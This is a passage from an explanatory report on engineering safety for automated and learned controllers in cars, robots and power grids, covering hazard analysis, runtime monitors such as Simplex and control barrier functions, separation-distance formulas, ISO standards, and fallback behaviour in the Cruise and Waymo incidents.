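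A controller can also apply sound rules in the wrong order of priority. During a planned test, a US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as instructed, and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile. Choosing the best-placed missile is reasonable in combat, but here that rule overrode the pilot's much more important choice of a harmless one.

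Other failures happen outside the operating domain. A rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. On a ferry, the ship's motion triggered the device. The cars could not drive off on arrival, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks came. Waymo's interim fix narrowed its operating domain by excluding conditions it had previously allowed.

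Faulty sensor data probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Sensors on its legs were supposed to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs would produce false signals, but nobody put this in the software requirements. The programmers also made the software start reading the sensors early, to spread the processor's workload. The software mistook a false signal for a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

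### Attacks as a cause of hazards

An attacker can cause any of these hazards. In December 2015, hackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. The breakers worked normally, and the hackers sent the commands through the usual channels.

Analysts using STPA cover security by also asking, in each scenario, whether someone could forge, alter, block or delay the command or measurement. At the substation, an attacker who made a voltage of 424 kilovolts read as 376 could cause the controller to raise it further. The attacker would not need to break into the controller, which would be responding correctly to the false reading.

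Attackers have more ways to compromise learned controllers, such as tampering with training data or designing inputs that the model will misread. Many operators may also use the same model or receive updates from the same supplier. Thapa and colleagues warn that one compromised supplier could then expose otherwise unrelated organisations, which would be a deliberate common-cause failure.

The most direct official guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with other American agencies and partners in six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The voluntary guidance advises operators to consider, before adopting AI, whether an established tool would do the job. It also advises that large language models "almost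 certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

CISA asks operators that use AI to limit its active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control. It also asks them to test the AI away from live equipment first, log its actions under a distinct identity, and include attacks on AI in their security planning. CISA says suppliers should disclose any AI built into their products and let the operator switch it off.

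The guidance also recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent route back in. This works well for forecasting or maintenance advice, but an AI that issues commands, like the controller at the Aramco gas plant, needs some route to the equipment and so cannot fully benefit from this protection. Fast learned controllers leave no time for human approval, so the guidance on testing, thresholds and returning to conventional control is more useful for them.

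### What the methods miss

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They helped develop and promote STPA, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Their examples still make a good case for looking for causes other than broken parts. Fault trees remain useful for calculating how often hardware will fail, because STPA is a worst-case analysis and gives no probabilities.

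STPA can also miss physical hazards in factories, because its diagrams show commands and information but usually leave out physical layout, such as how close two objects are. NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute, investigated an early robot death in which the back end of a robot trapped a man against a steel pole. He was outside the arm's working zone and had apparently assumed he was safe there. A floor plan would have shown the danger better than a control diagram. Analysts also have to decide where the system ends, so they can miss failures that cascade through equipment someone else owns.

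The hardest problem is that analysts can only list situations they think of. ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard, covers harm caused by systems that haven't failed but don't perform well enough. It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. The aim is to find the unknown dangerous ones so that engineers can change the design or restrict where the system operates.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, tried to automate this search. They point out that STPA can generate many scenarios, but few are the rare combinations most likely to expose a hidden weakness. Their system runs on a laptop and uses two language models. One proposes scenarios in batches of four and the other criticises them. They chose different models because a single model had tended to approve its own work.

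Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. After each simulation, a simple rule determined what to test next. If the robot crashed more than 24 times, visited less than three-quarters of the tiles on average or had a low success score, the first model wrote similar scenarios to explore that weakness. Otherwise it wrote new kinds of scenarios. They report that this method found more edge cases and hazards than the baseline methods.

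This is a promising way to search a large set of possibilities, but a circular room with stationary obstacles is far simpler than a warehouse. The models can vary only what the scenario format allows, here the positions, sizes and numbers of tiles and obstacles. The search could not have found the forklift accident unless someone had already thought to include loose plastic and a worker kneeling under the forks in the format.

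## Limiting what the controller can command

Hazard analysis will not find every situation in which a controller might issue a dangerous command, so engineers also add a program that checks each command just before it takes effect. The program determines whether the command would keep the system within safe limits, regardless of how the controller chose it. This is usually a far simpler problem than driving a car or balancing a grid, so engineers can verify the program even when the controller is too complex to verify.

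The unreliable controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The plane fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A program that continuously predicted the plane's path then rolled it level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The program worked without any means of detecting that the pilot was unconscious.

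### The Simplex arrangement

Many of these designs follow an arrangement called Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they were running. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. It works in four steps:

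1. The main controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The runtime monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. A switching rule asks whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state. If so, the command goes through.
4. If not, the backup controller's command replaces it.

The backup only has to be safe. In a car, it might only be able to brake in its lane, while the main controller handles junctions, cyclists and roadworks.

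The third step is to look ahead, because a failure can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no command can prevent the crash. Engineers can sometimes work out the boundary of the safe states in advance and store it as a formula. This is often impractical for systems with many variables, so the monitor instead simulates what the backup would do from the predicted state. These simulations become less accurate the further ahead they run.

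In the original design, engineers had to verify the backup beforehand. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that verification. The monitor tests each new backup plan, and if one fails, the system can follow the last plan that passed, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions among groups of F-16s, although the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

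Engineers also have to decide when the main controller regains control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional design it never does. The learned heating controller in Darmstadt regained control as soon as the temperature recovered. An immediate return can make the system switch repeatedly between controllers, which wears out valves and motors. One remedy is to leave the backup in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a person having investigated the fault. Phan and colleagues instead retrain the main controller after it proposes an unsafe command, to make it less likely to repeat the mistake.

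### Control barrier functions

Switching to a backup can be abrupt. The car in the earlier time budget is travelling at 30 metres a second towards an obstacle 100 metres away and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. A Simplex monitor could let it hold its speed until just over 75 metres from the obstacle, then make it brake as hard as possible. A filter based on a control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the method with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*.

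The engineer first writes a function h(x) of the system's state x. The safe set consists of all the states in which h(x) ≥ 0. For the car, h can be the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

h = distance − speed² ÷ (2 × 6) = 100 − 75 = 25 metres

The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. h can fall quickly when it is large but only slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it cannot fall at all. A system that starts inside the safe set therefore stays there.

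If a is the car's acceleration (negative when braking) and v is its speed, h changes at a rate of −v × (1 + a ÷ 6). Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives a limit on a. With α set to 1 per second,

a ≤ 6 × (α × h ÷ v − 1) = 6 × (25 ÷ 30 − 1) = −1 metre per second squared

The car must therefore already be braking slightly. The filter chooses the permitted command u that is closest to the one the main controller proposed:

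minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to the condition on h

If the main controller commands a constant speed, the filter makes the car brake at 1 metre per second squared, but if the controller commands braking at 3, the filter changes nothing. The required braking rises to the full 6 as h reaches zero. A larger α makes the filter more permissive. With α at 2, the car could still accelerate at up to 4 metres per second squared at this point.

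*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) defines h as a control barrier function only if, in every state, some available command satisfies the condition. This is easy to show for one car and one obstacle, because full braking always satisfies the condition while h is at or above zero. It is harder with several limits, since a car may need to brake for an obstacle in front but avoid braking because of a lorry behind. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, point out that the filter's calculation may then have no solution. For linear systems, they derive tests to establish beforehand whether a solution exists throughout a region. A designer who can't rule out such conflicts has to decide separately what the system should do when no command is safe.

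A filter can also stop a system from doing its job while keeping it safe. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how filters can make a system come to rest where the main controller alone would not, or circle endlessly. For instance, a mobile robot whose goal lies directly behind a pallet might stop in front of the pallet and stay there. That is harmless in a quiet aisle, but a car that did the same in a traffic lane would create a new hazard.

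### Shielding

A reinforcement learning program's early mistakes can hurt people if it trains on real equipment. A shield is a runtime monitor that checks the program's actions while it learns and replaces any that would break a safety rule, so the program can explore without taking dangerous actions.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes shields that enforce rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For example, a rule might require a robot to stay still after a gate opens until someone has closed the gate and pressed reset. Many factory rules have this form and are awkward to express as limits on distance or speed. The shield should normally stay in place after training, because a program whose training never included the consequences of a bad action may still propose it.

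### How close a robot may come to a person

Factories have used a simpler limit for years. In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor measures the distance between a person and a robot, and the robot must slow down or stop if that distance becomes too small. The minimum is

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Minimum distance between person and robot | |
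| v_h | Speed of the person towards the robot | 1.6 m/s |
| T_r | Time the system takes to react before braking starts | 0.1 s |
| T_s | Time the robot then takes to stop | 0.3 s |
| v_r | Speed of the robot towards the person | 1.0 m/s |
| B | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | Distance a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.2 m together with Z |
| Z | Error in the measured positions of person and robot | |

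With these values,

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres

More than half of this distance comes from the person's walking, which continues while the robot reacts and brakes. A slower robot needs less room because it stops sooner. If the robot moves at 0.5 metres a second and brakes at the same rate, T_s falls to 0.15 seconds, B to about 0.04 metres, and S to 0.69 metres.

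The formula agrees with the one in ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification for robots that work near people. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the specification's version as a sum of six terms, which differs only in listing the person's and the robot's position errors separately. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that these formulas have moved into Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025. The annex is normative, so anyone claiming to meet the standard has to follow it.

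The calculated minimum distance is only as accurate as its inputs. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), which assumes a person moves at 1.6 metres a second when their speed isn't measured, gives an example for a commercial arm moving at 5 metres a second. It calculates a minimum of 0.236 metres, before allowing for intrusion and for error in the person's position. But it assumes that the arm travels only 5 centimetres while stopping in a tenth of a second. If the arm braked at a steady rate, it would travel 25 centimetres in that time, which would raise the minimum to about 0.44 metres.

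Robots can slow down gradually instead of running at full speed until they have to stop. In the cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes, a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot's speed falls steadily from normal at the edge of the outer field to zero at the edge of the inner one. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) combines the separation rule with a barrier function h, based on the smallest distance predicted during braking, because the present distance can look safe while the gap is still closing.

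### What the 2025 robot standard requires

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the finished installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. It no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a whole application can be safe for shared work. For example, the same arm poses a different hazard when it carries a hot metal bolt instead of a box of paper tissues.

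Where contact is possible, the standard also offers limits on force and pressure. Hartmann and colleagues explain that it treats clamping a body part differently from hitting one that can recoil. An annex lists limits for 29 regions of the body. The company installing the robot now has to measure contact forces and pressures, which Hartmann and colleagues expect to make even simple installations more expensive.

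The 2025 edition also defines several safety functions that the 2011 edition did not spell out. One is a start and restart interlock, which addresses the danger behind the forklift death in Washington State and the more recent one in South Korea. Others monitor the robot's speed and confirm that it is standing still. Another annex sets minimum reliability levels for some safety functions. Companies must protect safety settings against unauthorised changes, partly with checksums, and assess the threat of cyberattacks. The list of tasks to consider in the risk assessment has grown from 10 to 22 and now covers everything from commissioning to disposal.

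Part 2 of the standard leaves important gaps. It excludes the hazards of movement when a robot rides on a mobile platform or driverless truck, and it does not cover places open to the public, although a robot's surroundings are hardest to predict in these settings. It also relies on the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which governs how far sensors must be from a machine. According to DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance body, the 2025 edition changes the extra distance that engineers must add for particular applications, so the two editions may require different distances for the same installation.

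### A learned controller on a simulated grid

*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) applies the same approach to grid frequency. The main controller is a Decision Transformer, a neural network similar to those behind language models, but which predicts the next action in a sequence instead of the next word. Every tenth of a second, it takes in about 700 measurements and the previous 3.2 seconds of data, then proposes changes to the output of 48 generators. Shamseldein trained it on 12 hours of simulated operation under a conventional controller, with random noise added to the commands. In use, it receives a target score higher than the conventional controller usually achieved, which leads it to combine the best parts of its training data.

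Each proposal then goes through two checks. The first limits how fast generators may change output, estimates the resulting flow on every power line, and compares flows and voltages with their limits:

new flows ≈ measured flows + H × change in generation

H is a table showing how much each line's flow changes when each generator's output changes. The flow estimate takes about 2 milliseconds. In one comparison with a full calculation, its largest error was 3.3 megawatts for changes of 300 megawatts.

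The second check uses a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real system. To save time, this one treats all the generators as a single spinning machine and predicts the next second of frequency. Ignoring damping, frequency starts to change at a rate of

60 × (power imbalance as a share of capacity) ÷ (2 × inertia)

Inertia, given here in seconds, measures how strongly the spinning machines resist a change of speed. With an inertia of 3.1 seconds, a sudden shortfall of 2% makes the frequency fall at about 0.19 hertz a second. The twin rejects a proposal if it predicts that the frequency would change faster than 0.5 hertz a second or fall to 59.4 hertz, the level at which the grid would start disconnecting customers automatically. After any rejection, ordinary automatic generation control takes over for that step. The whole cycle takes about 10 milliseconds.

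Shamseldein tested the design on a standard model of the grid in north-eastern North America, with 140 connection points and 233 lines. Wind turbines replaced the 14 largest generators, which cut inertia from about 5.2 to 3.1 seconds. Over 22 runs of 40 seconds each, the accumulated area control error fell from 0.26 megawatt-seconds to almost zero, and the checks replaced 0.78% of the commands.

The reduction of more than 99% is less impressive than it sounds because an error of 0.26 megawatt-seconds is already tiny on a grid of this size, as Shamseldein acknowledges, and the simulation forces supply and demand to balance at every step. The lowest frequency was 59.407 hertz with either controller, 0.007 hertz above the disconnection threshold. The learned controller cost about 2% more to run, and oscillations between regions died away more slowly under it, with a damping ratio of 0.0019 compared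 with 0.0051.

The rejection rates are more informative. The first check rejected every command from an early version because the jumps in output were too large. The final version did well at an inertia of 3.1 seconds, but at 4.1 and 5.2 seconds the checks replaced 99.9% of its commands, even though a grid with more inertia is normally easier to control. Shamseldein attributes the failure to training on the low-inertia grid, but the training data covered inertias from 3 to 8 seconds. In a separate test of different time steps, the checks replaced 95–100% of a retrained version's commands. The safety layer worked, since the fallback kept the frequency steady throughout, but an operator who bought this controller might be running the old one nearly all the time without noticing. Anyone using such a design should track the rejection rate, because a sudden rise suggests that the controller has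 left its operating domain.

### Where the guarantee ends

A runtime monitor's guarantee applies to its model of the system, and a real system always differs from the model. Shamseldein's twin can't detect generators in one region swinging against those in another, because it contains only one generator. When Shamseldein simulated the loss of each of 20 heavily loaded lines, the power-flow calculation failed in 19 cases. The paper attributes the failures to the calculation method, but they leave the controller's response to losing a line almost untested, even though this is among the most common emergencies on a grid.

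Equipment also changes with use. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that needs 1.90 metres of separation based on its nominal reaction time and braking, so a person 2.0 metres away seems to have 10 centimetres to spare. Under the day's actual conditions, the robot needs 2.86 metres, and the person is 86 centimetres too close. Heat, wear, a heavier load or a dirty sensor can all increase the distance needed. A humanoid robot's stopping time also depends on where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore gives only a worst-case distance based on measurements, and does not call it certified. The usual remedy is to design for the worst case, which makes machines slower and takes up more floor space.

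Bad sensor data can make a safeguard dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues note that a faulty navigation unit could make the F-16's system roll the plane upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its inputs and will not start a recovery if equipment it depends on has failed. At the 400-kilovolt substation, a monitor that shared the controller's voltage sensor would not protect against a falsified reading. A separate sensor costs more but removes this common-cause failure. Shamseldein has not yet tested the grid controller with delayed or corrupted measurements.

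Even with a good model and good data, someone has to choose the limits. If they are too tight, people turn the protection off. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would be enough to make F-16 pilots turn it off. To find an acceptable setting, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that the system would not be a nuisance if it acted less than 1.5 seconds before it was too late to avoid the ground. Lift doors can be set to intervene more readily, because reopening unnecessarily does little harm and closing on someone may do a lot.

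In factories, *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes tracking where people stand and redrawing the protective zones around robots to match. This could prevent many unnecessary stops. But a record of ordinary shifts may not include the rare but dangerous times when someone goes in to clear a jam.

Limits that are too loose are harder to notice than limits that are too tight, because they don't interrupt operation. The grid controller's first check allows a generator to change its output by 300 megawatts in a tenth of a second. Large power stations typically need minutes to change that much, so this limit would rarely restrain a real one.

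Some hazards can't be expressed as a limit on something the monitor can measure. A rule against passing a school bus while its signals are active is easy to write, but to enforce it the monitor has to recognise a school bus and its signals, and the car needed a learned controller to make that kind of judgement. If the monitor uses the same cameras as the controller and a similar network, it will probably make the same mistakes. A simple detector for flashing red lights would be easier to verify, but it would also stop the car for fire engines and level crossings.

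## Choosing what the system does when it cannot cope

A runtime monitor can block a dangerous command, but it cannot get a car out of a flooded street or a robot out of a busy aisle after its camera fails. For such situations, designers choose a fallback state that the system enters when it cannot continue. Vehicle standards call this the minimal risk condition, a misleading name because the remaining risk may be well above the minimum. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that SAE International's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

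### The choices

| Choice | What speaks for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | It needs the least working equipment. | The machine may block a junction or a fire exit. |
| Move to a safer place | It clears the way for others. | The machine has to sense and steer just after something has damaged or confused it. |
| Continue at reduced capability | Passengers reach their destination and customers keep their power. | The controller may overestimate what it can still do. |
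| Hand over to a person | A person may understand a scene that the software does not. | It takes a working connection, a free person and enough time. |
| Disconnect | It protects the equipment and anyone touching it. | Everyone else loses whatever the equipment was supplying. |

Most designs use several of these responses. Cruise, General Motors' former driverless taxi company, ranked malfunctions in five levels by how well the car could still drive. At the mildest level, the car finished its shift. At the next, it completed its trip under stricter limits and returned to the depot. A more serious fault made it pull over. If part of the main driving system failed, the car slowed gradually while avoiding junctions, and if the whole system failed, it stopped quickly in its lane.

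This is a sensible way to handle broken equipment, but a working car may also need to stay where it is. Cruise had separate rules for what a car should do after a collision, and in October 2023 those rules made a serious accident worse.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty self-driving Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian who had crossed against the signal was standing in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 miles an hour and ran over her with its left front wheel. The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

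Cruise (2024) published an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired, which found no evidence of faulty hardware or software. The software located the collision from the positions of objects it had been tracking just before the impact. By then the pedestrian was so close that the car hid most of her from its lidar, which could detect only a raised leg. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was programmed to stop in the outermost lane.

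The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was wrong on its map, so the software rejected the position and searched for a better one. The car finally stopped because the pedestrian's body made one wheel turn differently from the others, which triggered one of the fault levels. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Exponent says that the car may not have been able to avoid hitting her, but Koopman concludes from Exponent's own figures that braking immediately when she entered the lane would have been enough. They agree about the second movement. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

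Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. One of them had seen on the video that the pedestrian was thrown onto the bonnet. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff, even if it blocks traffic, and should not move until it has accounted for everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. Koopman also suggests that Cruise may have favoured pulling over because people had criticised its cars for blocking streets.

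Waiting is the better default after any impact that might involve a person, because driving over someone trapped does irreversible harm, while the harm from a blocked lane is usually reversible. Another vehicle could still hit the stationary car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), said its updated software would have kept the car stationary in this crash.

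A fallback also has to include what people do next. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors did.

### Waiting for an answer in a power cut

The power cut that caused Waymo's backlog of requests hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but their software sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. In effect, the fallback is to stop in place until a person decides. Waymo says it added these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars.

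Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to California's public utilities regulator. The first signals went dark around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. The backlog began to build at about 5 p.m. and left some cars stationary at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, so at most about 60 ended with someone retrieving the car. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for ordinary reasons such as congestion. The total also excludes shorter stops, although a car that blocks a junction for 90 seconds can hold up a lot of traffic.

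The filing mentions two cars that emergency workers had to move themselves. Stalled cars may have delayed emergency workers more than twice. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the regulator of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which supports this view. But making them wait for an answer was also a design choice. With a time limit, a car that got no answer could have pulled over, or gone ahead under the four-way-stop rule if its confidence was high enough. A time limit is also needed in case the request never arrives. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*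 (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and that an earthquake, flood or fire could freeze hundreds of robotaxis.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so cars there send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some decisions. Waymo has not said how often that check had prevented a mistake.

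### Crowds and floods

The causes of two strandings in 2026 are less clear, because the public accounts come from press reports and short company statements. On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic near San Francisco's Presidio after a fireworks display. According to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, some ran out of power and needed towing. An unoccupied car caught fire after driving over a firework, but nobody was hurt. Waymo said congestion had disrupted normal operations, which explains the delay in leaving but not why some cars had too little charge to wait.

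A stopped driverless car still uses power for its computers and sensors. If they draw 2 kilowatts and the battery has 10 kilowatt-hours left, the car can wait for five hours at most, and less if it must keep enough charge to drive home. A designer could have cars leave a crowded area, or find somewhere to park, before they have only enough charge left for the drive home.

On 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of the city. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that a Waymo car stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes, blocking one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. Stopping was safer for the car than driving into deep water, but it worsened the traffic jam. Driving into deep water was the defect behind Waymo's recall earlier in the year. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18,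 2026* lists another disabled car on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance. It paused the service at around 11 a.m. Neither its statement nor the press reports explain why the Oak Street car stopped where it did.

For the next storm, Waymo acted earlier. It stopped service across the Bay Area from 4 a.m. on 23 November, citing forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so the pause probably caused little disruption. Keeping cars at the depot is the safest fallback when there is a forecast, but a power cut or an earthquake comes without one.

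### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

A fixed robot arm is comparatively easy to stop. Springs press the brakes against its joints, and electric power holds them off. Cutting the power therefore locks the arm in place even if its software has crashed. Cutting the power can still cause harm, because the locked arm may keep a worker's hand trapped and a suction gripper may drop its load.

A humanoid robot needs constant small corrections from its motors to stay upright. Suppose its weight is concentrated 0.9 metres above its ankles and it is leaning by one degree when the ankle motors lose power. If its other joints stay stiff, it will be leaning by about 14 degrees after one second and will hit the floor less than a second later. If its knees give way, it may collapse sooner. A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit anyone within about that distance as it falls, so the minimum distance of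 1.09 metres calculated earlier for a fixed arm would not keep a person safe.

Engineers classify machine stops by how they handle power. A category 0 stop cuts power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts power, while a category 2 stop halts it but leaves the power on. A humanoid could use category 1 if it had time to kneel or sit down first, or category 2 if it could keep balancing. Both depend on its motors, battery and balance software, any of which may have failed. A separate balance controller and a reserve battery would help, but a robot with a failed leg motor may still have to fall, so people would need to be kept out of the area whenever it is standing.

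ISO 25785-1 is a new standard for industrial robots that must actively balance. Sipes (2026), in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, reports that this standard and a related one, ISO 26058-1, address the dangers of mobile robots, including those that collapse without power. Sipes describes both as "developed" but treats an established set of standards as still to come, and lists its absence among the barriers to widespread use of humanoids. In January 2026, companies that deployed two-legged robots therefore had to bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls themselves. An American technical report, TR R15.108, covers early work on the same problem for two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots.

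### Disconnecting from the grid

A power grid can't pull over, so its fallbacks sacrifice or separate part of the network to save the rest. In load shedding, relays automatically disconnect some customers when the frequency falls too far. Suppose a grid with an inertia of 3.1 seconds suddenly loses 10% of its supply. By the formula used earlier, the frequency starts to fall at

60 × 0.10 ÷ (2 × 3.1) ≈ 0.97 hertz a second

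The grid's frequency drops from 60 to 59.4 hertz in about 0.6 seconds. If the relays then disconnect 10% of demand, the frequency stops falling, and operators can bring it back up as they find more supply. Without the disconnection, the frequency would keep falling until power stations disconnected to protect their turbines, which would make the shortage worse.

Relays can deepen a power shortage by disconnecting the wrong customers. A neighbourhood with many rooftop solar panels, for example, may be sending power to the grid at midday. Load shedding is also the wrong remedy when the grid's voltage is already too high, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which can raise the voltage further.

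Islanding means that part of the grid separates and keeps running on its own supply. A hospital with batteries and a generator can do this deliberately. It must match supply to demand, have at least one device that sets the frequency, and synchronize its voltage with the main grid's before reconnecting. An accidental island is dangerous because a solar farm may keep a line live after a repair crew has switched off the main supply. Inverters therefore usually have protection that disconnects them if they seem to be cut off from the main grid.

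Ride-through means staying connected during a disturbance. Grid rules typically state how far the voltage or frequency may stray, and for how long, before a device may disconnect. Ride-through conflicts with protection against accidental islands. An inverter that measures an abnormal voltage may be the only source feeding a line where a crew is about to start work, or it may be connected to a weakened grid that would weaken further if it disconnected.

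Disconnecting protects the inverter from damage in either case, but it can put the network at risk. Suppose ten solar farms each absorb 31 megavars near the 400-kilovolt substation from the earlier example, where every 50 megavars absorbed lowers the voltage by one kilovolt. The first farm is set to disconnect at 424 kilovolts, the second at 424.5, and so on up to 428.5. When the first disconnects, the voltage rises by about 0.6 kilovolts, which is enough to disconnect the second. The rest follow, and the voltage reaches about 430 kilovolts. Disconnections that drove the voltage higher also contributed to the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

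Designers can reduce this danger by setting each limit close to the level that would damage the equipment, and by adding a short delay so that a brief spike does not trigger the limit. They can't remove the limit, because an inverter that burns out also stops supporting the grid, and replacing it takes much longer than restarting one that shut down to protect itself.

### Testing a fallback

A fallback needs testing throughout the operating domain, because the same response may be safe in one place and dangerous in another. Testers list the events that can trigger the fallback and combine them with the conditions they might occur in. For a car, six triggers, 12 kinds of road, five kinds of weather, and day or night make 720 combinations. Testers can run most of these in a simulator and repeat a sample on a test track to check that the simulator is realistic. The tests should include awkward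 places, such as level crossings, tunnels and the exit of a fire station, and a collision that leaves a dummy under the car.

Testers should stop a factory robot while it carries its heaviest load, while a dummy hand is caught in it and, if it is a humanoid, at every stage of its stride. Grid engineers can test an inverter's settings at midday and night-time output on a laboratory supply that imitates faults. They can then cut the inverter off from the supply to check that it does not keep powering a disconnected line.

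Each test should last as long as help might realistically take to arrive. A car that is safe at the roadside for two minutes may have a flat battery after six hours. The tester should also remove whatever the fallback relies on, such as the phone network, the map or the remote staff, and check what the machine does.

The next stage is to trigger the fallback in many units at once, first ten, then 100, then the whole fleet. Most of this has to happen in simulation, though a company can rehearse the human response with its real staff. For cars, the tester measures how long requests wait, how many junctions are blocked and how long recovery takes. If 60 cars need collecting and ten crews take half an hour for each, the last car will be in the way for three hours. In a warehouse, a wireless failure could stop every mobile robot where it stands, so the test should check whether people can still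 reach the fire exits. On a grid, the simulation should give all the inverters the same abnormal voltage and count how many disconnect.

The test should continue until every unit is working normally again, because units that return to normal at the same time can cause a new disturbance. If 10,000 home batteries each start charging at 5 kilowatts the moment the frequency recovers, they add 50 megawatts of demand. Giving each battery a random delay of up to ten minutes would spread out the increase.

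## Checking what the controller is really optimising

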